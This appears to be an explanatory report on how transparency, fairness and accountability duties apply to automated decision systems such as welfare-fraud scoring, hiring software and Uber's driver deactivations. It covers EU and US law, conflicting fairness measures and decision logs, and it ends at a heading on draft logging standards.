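# How transparency and accountability duties are carried out for automated decision systems in use

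## Automated decisions and the duties owed to the people they affect

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or produces scores, rankings or recommendations that people use to make such decisions. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, welfare offices use them to select claims for checking, and platforms use them to suspend workers' accounts. EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), an overview by a US digital rights group, also lists landlords, courts, insurance companies and the police as users. Laws in many countries require these organisations to be transparent, accountable and fair to the people affected. In practice, these duties depend on a few tools, such as logs, audits and human review.

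### Hiring, welfare and driver accounts

The US company Workday sells employers software for handling job applications, with one feature that compares a résumé with a job posting and another that measures how well an application fits an opening. Derek Mobley, a job seeker, sued the company for discrimination. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) has provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age discrimination claim together, based on the allegation that Workday's AI recommendation system is used to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". The parties still dispute whether the software disadvantaged them.

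In 2023 Amsterdam tested a system called Smart Check, which labelled each application for welfare benefits as worth investigating or not. Staff handled the next steps, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch public list of government algorithms.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 in August 2026 after finding that its software suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and suspended or permanently closed them when customer ratings fell too low. The authority found no human intervention in these decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by CNIL, the French regulator that worked with it on the case. A driver with a blocked account cannot take rides and earns nothing. Uber rejects the decision and says it will appeal. In Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver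 suspensions* (2026), a spokesperson pointed to human reviews and to drivers' opportunities to dispute the platform's actions.

As the regulator describes them, the deactivations are fully automated, because the software both makes the decision and puts it into effect. Smart Check is decision support, because its label goes to an official who decides. Some systems do both, such as a Dutch welfare algorithm in the Algorithm Register that applies fixed rules to a recipient's wage data, then either deducts the income from the benefit automatically or passes the case to an employee.

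The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a decision as partly automated whenever software contributes to it, even if an officer makes the final decision. The contribution may be a summary, a score or one step in a chain of decisions. The guide covers every technique from fixed rules to generative AI, provided the software assists or replaces human judgement. Software that only applies an age limit of 18 from a regulation is out of scope, because applying the limit requires no judgement.

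Software that applies a simple rule can count as an automated decision system. According to a lawsuit by the EEOC (2025), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, the tutoring company iTutorGroup programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, which excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. The software used no machine learning or statistics, but it is an automated decision system under the Canadian test because the company set the rule itself.

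The definition of an automated decision system determines which systems are examined. In *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, Richardson (2022) argues that legislators have too often defined these systems in mathematical or technical terms, which lets systems escape scrutiny. Her definition starts from the software's effects on people, whether it aids human decision-makers or replaces them, and she applies it to teacher evaluation systems and gang databases.

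Three parties recur throughout. The provider is the organisation that builds or sells the system, the deployer is the organisation that uses it to decide about people, and the affected person is the one about whom the system decides. Sometimes one organisation is both provider and deployer, as Amsterdam was. Rotterdam, by contrast, built its welfare scoring model with help from the multinational Accenture. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, established this in *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* after obtaining the model.

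The division of roles can be disputed, so a rejected job applicant who wants an answer may first have to work out whom to ask. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday, in a court filing of November 2026, described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged". Workday also said that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features for itself.

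### One claim in a city welfare office

In Amsterdam's pilot, the city welfare office scored benefit claims for likely error and investigated those with high scores. Most of the difficulties with automated decisions arise at some stage in handling a single claim this way.

When a resident applies for benefits, the application goes to the Income Support department and, like every other application, to the Smart Check software. Smart Check uses the claimant's address and housing situation from the population register, and any earlier benefits, assets and income from the department's own files.

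The model calculates its score from 15 variables, called features, drawn from these data. None of them is explicitly gender or racial background, though the designers knew that some could act as stand-ins, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city trained the model on past investigations, so it scores a new claim by how closely it resembles claims that officials had judged worth investigating. A claim can resemble those without being wrong. If caseworkers were too quick to suspect some groups, the model can reproduce that bias.

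The result is a risk score, and a threshold determines what action follows. In Amsterdam the threshold was 0.56. Claims scoring above it went to the enforcement department, while those below it took the ordinary route. Choosing the threshold is partly a policy decision, because a lower one catches more faulty claims but also puts more people who have done nothing wrong under investigation. Rotterdam scored people already on benefits. According to Lighthouse Reports, from 2017 to 2021 officials there ranked all recipients by score and investigated from the top of the list, on average about 1,000 people a year. Whether a recipient was investigated therefore depended on how everyone else had scored.

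In Amsterdam, an enforcement employee first checked whether a labelled claim deserved investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated, with powers to request bank statements, summon the claimant to meetings and visit the claimant's home. The investigator then advised a third employee, in Income Support, who granted, rejected or dismissed the claim. Claims without the label stayed with Income Support, whose staff could still refer them to enforcement if something looked odd.

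The office then writes to the claimant with its decision and the reasons for it. A claimant who disagrees can object to the city and, if that fails, go to court. The letter is about the benefit, so it gives reasons such as undeclared savings or a missing document, and the office need not mention a score. A claimant who received the full benefit after a home visit has no refusal to appeal against.

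Amsterdam, which shelved the pilot in November 2023, said in its Algorithm Register entry that the pilot involved no automated decision-making because an employee made the final decision. That is true of the decision to pay the benefit, but less clearly true of the decision to investigate. The Government of Canada includes launching an investigation into someone's conduct among its examples of administrative decisions. By that standard, the office makes two decisions about each claimant, whether to investigate and whether to pay, and the software influences the first. How much it influences that decision varies. Amsterdam required an employee to confirm the label. According to Rotterdam's description in the Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city invited the highest scorers to an interview unless, for example, they had recently been investigated. The score therefore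 nearly determined who was investigated in Rotterdam, although an income consultant still decided about the benefit.

### Transparency, fairness and accountability

Laws and policy documents tend to name these three duties together, but an organisation can meet one while failing another.

Transparency means that people outside the organisation can get information about the system, such as the fact that the city uses it, a general account of how it works, or the part it played in a particular case. The information has to suit whoever needs it. A researcher can use a list of the system's 15 features, but a claimant cannot learn from it why they are being investigated.

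Fairness concerns how people are treated. Each person is owed correct data, a chance to be heard, and the same handling as others in the same position. Fairness also applies to groups, for instance whether the office wrongly investigates people without Dutch citizenship more often than citizens. Group fairness can be measured in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same system. Transparency does not make a system fair. If iTutorGroup had printed its alleged age rule on the application form, the rule would have been just as discriminatory.

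Accountability is the hardest of the three to define. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever is entitled to the account and can react to it, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament, an auditor or the affected person. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but researchers on algorithms have adopted his model, including Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) in *Accountability Capture*.

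The relationship has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and, particularly after a failure, why. Then the forum questions the actor because either the information or the conduct looks inadequate. Finally, the forum judges the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. All three stages take place after the conduct. Consulting residents before the city buys a system may be a good idea, but Bovens counts it as participation rather than accountability because there is no conduct yet to justify. The prospect of having to answer for its conduct later can still influence what an organisation does beforehand.

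Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, even if the forum never uses it, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but can be very effective in obtaining redress. The forum also need not impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, usually cannot enforce its recommendations and relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, is stricter about sanctions and adds that the judgement should lead to changes in the system, because the purpose of accountability is better conduct in future.

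Kun sometimes writes as though the AI itself were the actor. That reading does not help much with the welfare office, because a fine or a lost election can matter a good deal to the city that runs a scoring model but has no effect on the model. So the actor is the deployer, or the provider for the things that only the provider controls. The actor answers to several forums with different powers. A court can overturn the decision on one claim, a data protection authority can fine the city, and the city council can demand that officials stop using the system.

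If the city only publishes the features, the threshold and the error rates on its website, it is transparent but not accountable. Anyone can read them, but the city does not have to answer readers' questions and can carry on as before whatever they think. Bovens calls openness a prerequisite for accountability but not accountability itself, because publication does not ensure that any particular forum will examine what is published.

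Auditors of Rotterdam's system found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site. A recipient might have somewhere to complain about a cut in benefits but still be unable to complain about being flagged, because nobody had disclosed it.

The Uber case includes every part of the accountability process. In 2020 a French human rights association complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took the case because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands, gathered evidence and reached a judgement. In December 2023 Uber was fined EUR 10 million for failing to inform drivers, a transparency failure. A far larger fine, for the automated decisions, followed in 2026, six years after the complaint. An appeal has been announced, so a court may consider the case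 next.

### The seven tools

None of these forums can do much without records. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish between records from a system, which show what it did in operation, and records about a system, which show how an organisation commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. The score that Smart Check gave one claimant on one day is a record from the system, while a risk assessment from before the pilot is a record about it. A court hearing a single appeal will mostly want records from the system, but a council deciding whether to keep the system will want both kinds.

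The table lists the seven tools that produce such information or act on it. The last column gives the duty each tool mainly serves, though most are also somewhat relevant to the other duties.

| Tool | When it operates | Who produces it | Who receives it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs: automatic records of events in a running system | At each event during use | The system, as provider and deployer have set it up | Deployer; regulators, auditors and courts on request | Accountability |
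| Impact assessments: written forecasts of harms and safeguards | Before use, with updates during it | Deployer, with information from the provider | Deployer's management; regulators; the public if published | Accountability |
| Audits: examinations against a stated standard | Before or during use, at intervals or after a complaint | Someone who did not build the system and does not run it | Deployer or provider; regulators, councils and parliaments | Fairness and accountability |
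| Registers: public lists of systems | During use, sometimes before and after | Deployer | The public | Transparency |
| Explanations: reasons for a particular decision | With the decision or on request | Deployer, with information from the provider | Affected person | Transparency |
| Human review: examination by a person with authority to change the decision | Before the decision takes effect, or after a challenge | Deployer's staff | Affected person | Fairness |
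| Monitoring: continuing checks on results and faults | Throughout use | Deployer and provider | Their own managers; regulators after serious incidents | Fairness and accountability |

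## What the law requires and what it leaves undecided

Laws in Europe and the United States require most of these seven tools in some settings, but often in much vaguer terms than the tools themselves. A deployer may have to treat people fairly, explain a decision in a meaningful way or use a system of appropriate accuracy, and neither the deployer nor a rejected applicant can tell from the text whether the duty has been met. Such a duty is unspecified, meaning that the law doesn't say what would satisfy it. Some legislators chose open wording on purpose, while others expected someone else to supply the details, which are now overdue.

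### The main sources of duty

In the European Union, the most general duties come from Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation that processes personal data, whatever technique it uses. Article 5(1)(a) requires the organisation responsible for the processing, called the controller, to process data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". For an automated decision system, the controller is normally the deployer. Article 5(2), the accountability principle, makes the controller responsible for complying with this and the other principles in Article 5, and requires it to "be able to demonstrate compliance". A company that breaches the principles risks a fine of up to EUR 20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Other articles contain narrower duties on explanations, impact assessments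 and fully automated decisions.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, so the existing GDPR text applies.

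The Commission's version would make it easier for companies to refuse some requests for personal data and to justify fully automated decisions. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study in which a trade union institute applied the proposed wording to four past workplace cases and concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger legal position. Member states have resisted parts of the proposal. The first Council draft appeared to drop the restructuring of the article on automated decisions, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council's May draft still clarified that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it (Council of the EU, 2026). None of the planned GDPR changes that the presidency listed in June would define fairness (Council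 of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026).

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's principles after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on fully automated decisions. Since February 2026, British organisations no longer need one of a few permitted grounds to make most such decisions. They must still inform the person affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

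Public bodies also have older duties under administrative law. In many countries, an authority must give reasons for a decision against someone and hear that person, usually beforehand. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes both duties on the EU's own institutions. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act requires Amsterdam's welfare office to give sound reasons for each decision and, with an exception for some financial decisions, to hold a hearing before an adverse one. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. These duties apply to the decision about the benefit whether or not an official used software, but it is much less clear that they cover the score that led the office to investigate.

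Among the systems it allows on the market, the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets the strictest duties for those it classes as high-risk. These include software that filters job applications and software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its data for bias, document the system, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it in use.

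None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring and welfare software, and a year later for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Nine days before the first deadline, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to its recitals, the dates were moved because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing.

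Many systems will stay outside the rules after those dates. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. The relevant date is when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that the provider first sold in early 2027, and neither of them would owe the high-risk duties as long as the design was the same. For existing systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The article gives this extra time only to systems already on the market or in use when the rules begin, although the law firm Cooley lists 2030 as the deadline for public-sector systems generally. A city that introduces a newly developed welfare model in 2028 has to comply from the start.

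The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions. Duties come from discrimination and credit law, and increasingly from state rules. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 but replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the original's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops compulsory impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), which attributes the change to concerns about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

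Colorado's AI law is now mainly a transparency law. It covers software that materially influences important decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending and essential government services, and it requires disclosures about adverse outcomes. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes that this depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that a lawsuit by the company x.AI could also delay it.

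In 2025, California's privacy agency adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, such as hiring or lending. Businesses already using it this way have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to notify people before using the technology, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how they used it to decide about them. Separate California regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the related records for four years.

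### Five kinds of unspecified duty

The most common gap is that the law uses a term of degree without giving a number or a test for it. Article 15 of the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. According to Skadden's summary, Colorado's definition of an adverse outcome depends on whether a decision "materially reduces" someone's access to an opportunity or service. If half of the claims that a welfare model flags turn out to be correct, the model may be accurate enough to justify a second look at the paperwork, but hardly a home visit.

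The EU has removed one vague standard from the AI Act. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Since July 2026 they have only had to support the development of such literacy, and they need not "guarantee any specific level" of it in any individual. In practice an organisation should document its training but need not certify anyone's competence, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), although deployers of high-risk systems will face stricter requirements for the people who oversee those systems.

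The law does not choose a measure of fairness either. The GDPR simply uses the word "fairly". More concretely, Article 10 of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for "possible biases" that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take "appropriate measures" against them, but it does not specify which statistic would reveal a bias or how large a difference would matter. Testing for bias may also require data on ethnicity or health, which the GDPR generally forbids organisations to process. The AI Act's new Article 4a therefore permits providers and deployers to process such data where strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. The article may allow a welfare office to check whether its model produces worse outcomes for one ethnic group, but for deployers it "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

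Some laws let the regulated party decide, at least at first, whether the rules apply to it. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system on the high-risk list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no "significant risk of harm", for instance by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider makes this assessment, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. According to Cooley, the Commission wanted to abolish the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it in simplified form. A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, which limits the exemption for systems that score people.

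The American rules raise the same difficulty. Colorado's law depends on whether a system materially influences a decision, and California's on whether technology replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. A California employer is outside the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions if its recruiters understand a ranking tool, consider other information and have authority to depart from the ranking. In Colorado the same tool could be covered, because a ranking can influence a recruiter who is free to ignore it. In both states the employer will usually be the first to judge how much its recruiters rely on the tool, and an applicant will rarely have evidence to dispute that judgement.

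Other duties have no named recipient. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate compliance but does not specify to whom. Regulators can demand the evidence under other articles, and a court can expect it in a lawsuit, but affected people have no general right to see it. In Bovens's terms, the organisation must have an account ready even though a forum might never ask for it. The AI Act has a milder version of this gap. A provider that considers its system not high-risk must document why, and national authorities can request the document. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documentation about AI systems by asking the authority that supervises the market, but they first have to know that there is a system worth asking about.

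The last gap is that these laws do not state a consequence for a bad result. Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider's instructions to declare the system's accuracy, and a provider that declares a poor figure has met that requirement. Whether the figure is too low to be appropriate is a separate question, and the Act sets no threshold for deciding it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the results of a bias audit of their hiring software but does not set a result that the software must achieve. After a bad result, an applicant can still bring a discrimination claim against the employer under other laws.

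### When measures of fairness conflict

Fairness is difficult to assess partly because numbers are missing, but also because there are several reasonable measures of it and a system usually cannot satisfy them all at once. A welfare office that scores claims for likely error, as Amsterdam did, is one example.

Four quantities matter. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group's claims that contain errors. Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged claims that contain errors. The miss rate, or false negative rate (FNR), is the share of faulty claims that the model fails to flag. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct claims that it flags, which for an honest claimant is the risk of being wrongly suspected.

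These quantities are tied together. Out of *N* claims, *pN* contain errors, and the model catches (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For every faulty claim it catches, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV correct ones. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged claims by the number of correct claims, (1 − *p*) × *N*, gives:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, in work on scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. It follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for fixed rules as well as machine learning models.

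Suppose the office compares two groups of 1,000 claims each, with errors in 20% of Group A's claims and 10% of Group B's. In both groups, half of the claims the model flags are faulty (a PPV of 0.5), and the model misses 30% of the faulty claims (an FNR of 0.3).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims containing errors | 200 | 100 |
| Correct claims | 800 | 900 |
| Faulty claims flagged | 140 | 70 |
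| Correct claims flagged | 140 | 70 |
| All claims flagged | 280 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 7.8% |

Flagged claims are equally likely to be faulty in both groups, and faulty claims are equally likely to be missed. But an honest claimant in Group A is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as an honest claimant in Group B.

The city could instead require a false positive rate of 7.8% for both groups, but then the miss rate or precision would have to differ between them. If the miss rates stayed equal, precision would be about 69% in Group A and 50% in Group B, so a flag would be weaker evidence against people in Group B. If precision stayed equal, the model would miss about 69% of Group A's faulty claims and only 30% of Group B's. A better model can reduce all the error rates, but the conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags a correct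 claim. Setting a separate threshold for each group would also carry legal risk, because the city would be treating people with identical scores differently because of their group.

There are reasonable arguments for each choice. Managers with few investigators will care about precision because it determines how many investigations are worthwhile. A council concerned about public money may want equal miss rates, so that no group's errors go undetected more often than another's. Honest claimants have most reason to care about the false positive rate. A duty to process data "fairly" does not alone settle which choice should prevail.

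Discrimination law narrows the question somewhat. EU law treats a neutral-looking practice as indirect discrimination if it puts an ethnic group, for example, at "a particular disadvantage" without adequate justification. If Groups A and B were ethnic groups, a claimant could point out that the model flags 28% of Group A and 14% of Group B. The city would reply that errors are twice as common in Group A. A court would then have to decide whether the model was an appropriate and necessary way to find those errors, and both terms are again matters of degree.

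The city's reply also assumes that it knows the base rates. An office normally learns whether a claim is correct only by investigating it. If officials investigated Group A more closely in the past, they will have found more of its errors, and the recorded gap between the groups may partly reflect that closer scrutiny. The need to investigate claims also affects which measure an office reports. If it is free to choose, it will probably report precision, because staff can calculate that from the flagged claims they investigate anyway. To estimate the miss rate or the false positive rate, they would also have to investigate some unflagged claims, ideally a random sample.

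### Who fills the gaps

Courts fill some gaps case by case. The GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and European regulators have said in guidance that a decision falls outside that category only if human involvement is meaningful. Four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts in court. According to Turki, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention in three of the cases, because the company had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The ruling gives later deployers fairly definite criteria to check, but it came about only because the drivers had the evidence and support to sue.

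Regulators and ministries can clarify the law without waiting for a lawsuit. California's agency wrote a test of what human involvement requires, and a British minister can make regulations specifying when human involvement counts as meaningful. The European Commission must issue guidelines on the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and the 2026 amendment requires them to cover deployers' duties too. The Commission was also supposed to adopt a binding template for providers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale, but the amendment now requires only a voluntary one, by 2 September 2027. The European Union said this change would give providers more flexibility.

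The EU relies mainly on harmonised standards for the technical requirements of the AI Act. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to draft a standard, and committees of experts nominated through national standards bodies write it. If the Commission accepts the standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't has to prove in some other way that its system is, for example, appropriately accurate.

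The Commission requested the AI standards in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards were late, which was a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, because companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance "without finalized benchmarks", as Cooley puts it. The Commission can adopt substitutes called common specifications if suitable standards do not arrive.

Even finished standards will probably leave part of the fairness gap open. A committee can specify how to test a system for differences between groups, how large the sample should be and what to record. It has much less standing to decide how many honest claimants a city may wrongly suspect to find one more faulty claim, because that is a political question and its members are not elected. The standard will probably require providers to choose a fairness measure, justify it and test against it, which leaves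 the choice to them. Companies also have more time and money than claimants' groups to spend on committee work. Standards organisations have traditionally sold their texts, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards.

The presumption covers only the requirements for the system itself, not the deployer's duties in using it. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out the compliance assessment, and no outside body checks it before sale. Independent assessment bodies are involved mainly for biometric systems and AI in regulated products.

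Deployers settle the questions that courts, regulators and standards bodies have left open by using the system. Amsterdam had to choose a threshold for its pilot, and no statute required the 0.56 it chose. An employer that buys ranking software has to decide how far down the list its recruiters will read. Until someone challenges them, these choices determine what a word such as "appropriate" means for the people affected.

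### The case for and against open wording

Open wording has advantages because a legislature cannot list every use in advance, and the acceptable error rate differs between a tool that sorts letters and one that stops a family's income. General wording also remains usable as practices change. The GDPR's drafters did not have to foresee every way a platform might manage its drivers when they finished the text in 2016, and a court could still apply it when Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts.

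A precise rule can also encourage an organisation to do only what the rule requires. The American four-fifths rule treats one group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the most selected group's. An employer could adjust its software until the ratio reaches 81% and stop there, even if the software still rejects good applicants for no sensible reason. A general duty of fairness lets a regulator look beyond the ratio. A vague duty can even work against the deployer, because the accountability principle requires it to show that its conduct was good enough. Uber, for example, lost on human intervention because of what it had failed to demonstrate.

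The main objection to open wording is that it lets the regulated party define its own duty. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to vague civil rights prohibitions by creating anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Courts gradually came to accept these as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked. A deployer could benefit in the same way by choosing the fairness measure on which its system does best and reporting the good result. Affected people would struggle to object, because they cannot easily tell whether anyone has breached a duty with no stated content. Open wording also burdens conscientious deployers, such as a small city that may spend heavily on lawyers or give up a useful system because nobody can tell it in advance what would be enough to comply.

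In 1992, the legal economist Louis Kaplow offered a way to weigh precise rules against open standards. A precise rule takes more work to write, while an open standard takes more work to apply because people have to interpret it each time. Precision is therefore worth the effort when the same situation arises very often, which is common with automated decisions. One piece of hiring software may apply the same method to millions of applications, so working out in advance what it must achieve takes little effort per person. The argument is weaker where uses differ a lot or the technology changes quickly, because a detailed rule may be out of date before it has saved enough work to justify writing it.

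The need for flexibility is a good reason not to fix one accuracy level for every system, and perhaps not to prescribe a single fairness measure, but it is a weak reason for leaving out who receives an audit or what happens when a system fails it. A legislature could let each deployer choose its fairness measure and still require it to record the choice before use, give reasons, send the results to a named regulator and suspend the system if it misses the deployer's own target.

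## Logs and records of individual decisions

People often challenge a decision months later, by which time the organisation has updated its data and the staff involved may have left. Whoever reviews the decision has to rely on what the organisation recorded at the time, in the log and in documents about the system such as design specifications, purchase approvals and training manuals. For example, a reviewer could use the log to find the score Amsterdam's software gave a claim, but would need the documents to learn why the city set the threshold at 0.56.

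### Reconstructing one decision

The following example is invented but follows Amsterdam's procedure. In October, a claimant asks why the welfare office investigated her in May, and the office finds a record with eight fields. At 10:42 on 9 May, version 1.3 of the model calculated a score of 0.58 from 15 values in her data. This was above the threshold of 0.56, so the software flagged the claim. Two days later, employee E17 opened the file, saw that the March bank statement was missing, and sent the claim for investigation.

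The table shows what the office could no longer establish if it lost any one of the fields.

| Field | Entry for this claim | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 May, 10:42 | Which data and office instructions were current? |
| Input values | 15 values, including three adults at the address | Did the model use a wrong fact, such as a former tenant still on the register? |
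| Model and rule version | Model 1.3, routing rule 2 | Was this the software that the city had tested and approved? |
| Score | 0.58 | Was it a narrow case, and does a rerun give the original result? |
| Threshold | 0.56 | Did the label follow from the score? |
| Who saw it | Employee E17, 11 May | Did this person have the training and authority to decide? |
| What they did | Confirmed the label | Did a person decide, or did the label take effect automatically? |
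| Why | "March bank statement missing" | Did the employee have any reason apart from the score? |

The office can sometimes work out a missing field from the others. If it has lost the score, it can run the 15 stored values through version 1.3 again, provided it kept a working copy of that version and not just its number. Lost input values are harder to replace. By October the population register may have removed the former tenant from the claimant's address, and a rerun on the corrected data might give a score of 0.51. The office could then wrongly conclude that the software had never flagged her. A lost reason can't be worked out from the other fields, and E17 may not remember one claim out of hundreds.

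Reruns are less reliable with generative AI. A language model that summarises a claimant's file usually generates text partly at random, so rerunning it on the same file can produce a different summary. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time a decision is disputed. A deployer that relies on such summaries therefore has to store each one.

Judging a decision takes more than being able to repeat it. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a payment that a fraud model scores at 0.72. Staff review only payments that score 0.75 or higher, so this one goes through and later turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator can confirm both numbers from the log, but also has to know why 0.75 was the right threshold for that type of payment. That reason is usually in a document, if it was recorded at all.

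Solozobov also divides the necessary evidence into six groups and rates how much of it different designs produce. In his ratings, software with fixed rules produces five of the groups because of how it is built, machine learning models produce much less, and systems in which several AI agents delegate tasks to each other produce none of the six completely. He based these ratings on analysis of the designs, not on inspections of deployed systems. He also points out that when a system combines a model and rules, as in the welfare example, the two parts may write to separate logs with different retention periods. The office could then still have the score after it has deleted the record of the rule.

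### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires the provider to build the logging function and whoever controls the logs to keep them. The 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex postponed these duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems but did not change the wording of the three relevant articles.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces in its online guide, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. A welfare model's provider would presumably log faults and version changes. The article does not list scores, but the provider probably has to log them too, since a city can hardly monitor a model without its output.

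Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets a fixed minimum for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as camera systems used to find wanted people in a crowd. These logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. For hiring and welfare software, the Act requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and it is initially up to the provider to decide what that means. One provider might store all 15 input values for every claim, while another might store only the score and the time, and the text does not clearly exclude either choice.

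Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26(6) imposes the same duty on deployers (artificialintelligenceact.eu; European Commission guide). Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If an employer rents ranking software that runs on the provider's servers, the provider probably controls the logs and the employer may have nothing to keep. If an applicant complains, the employer's ability to get a copy then depends largely on its contract.

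Six months is short compared with many disputes. Uber's fine for automated decisions, for example, came six years after the complaint. A European deployer of hiring software could cite California's four-year rule to argue that an "appropriate" period is several years, but data protection law forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than necessary. A deployer that knows about a dispute has a good reason to keep the relevant entries, but someone who never learned that software had scored them is unlikely to complain in time.

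A retention policy does not guarantee that logs will be available. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but many cannot prove that the policy covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### The draft logging standards

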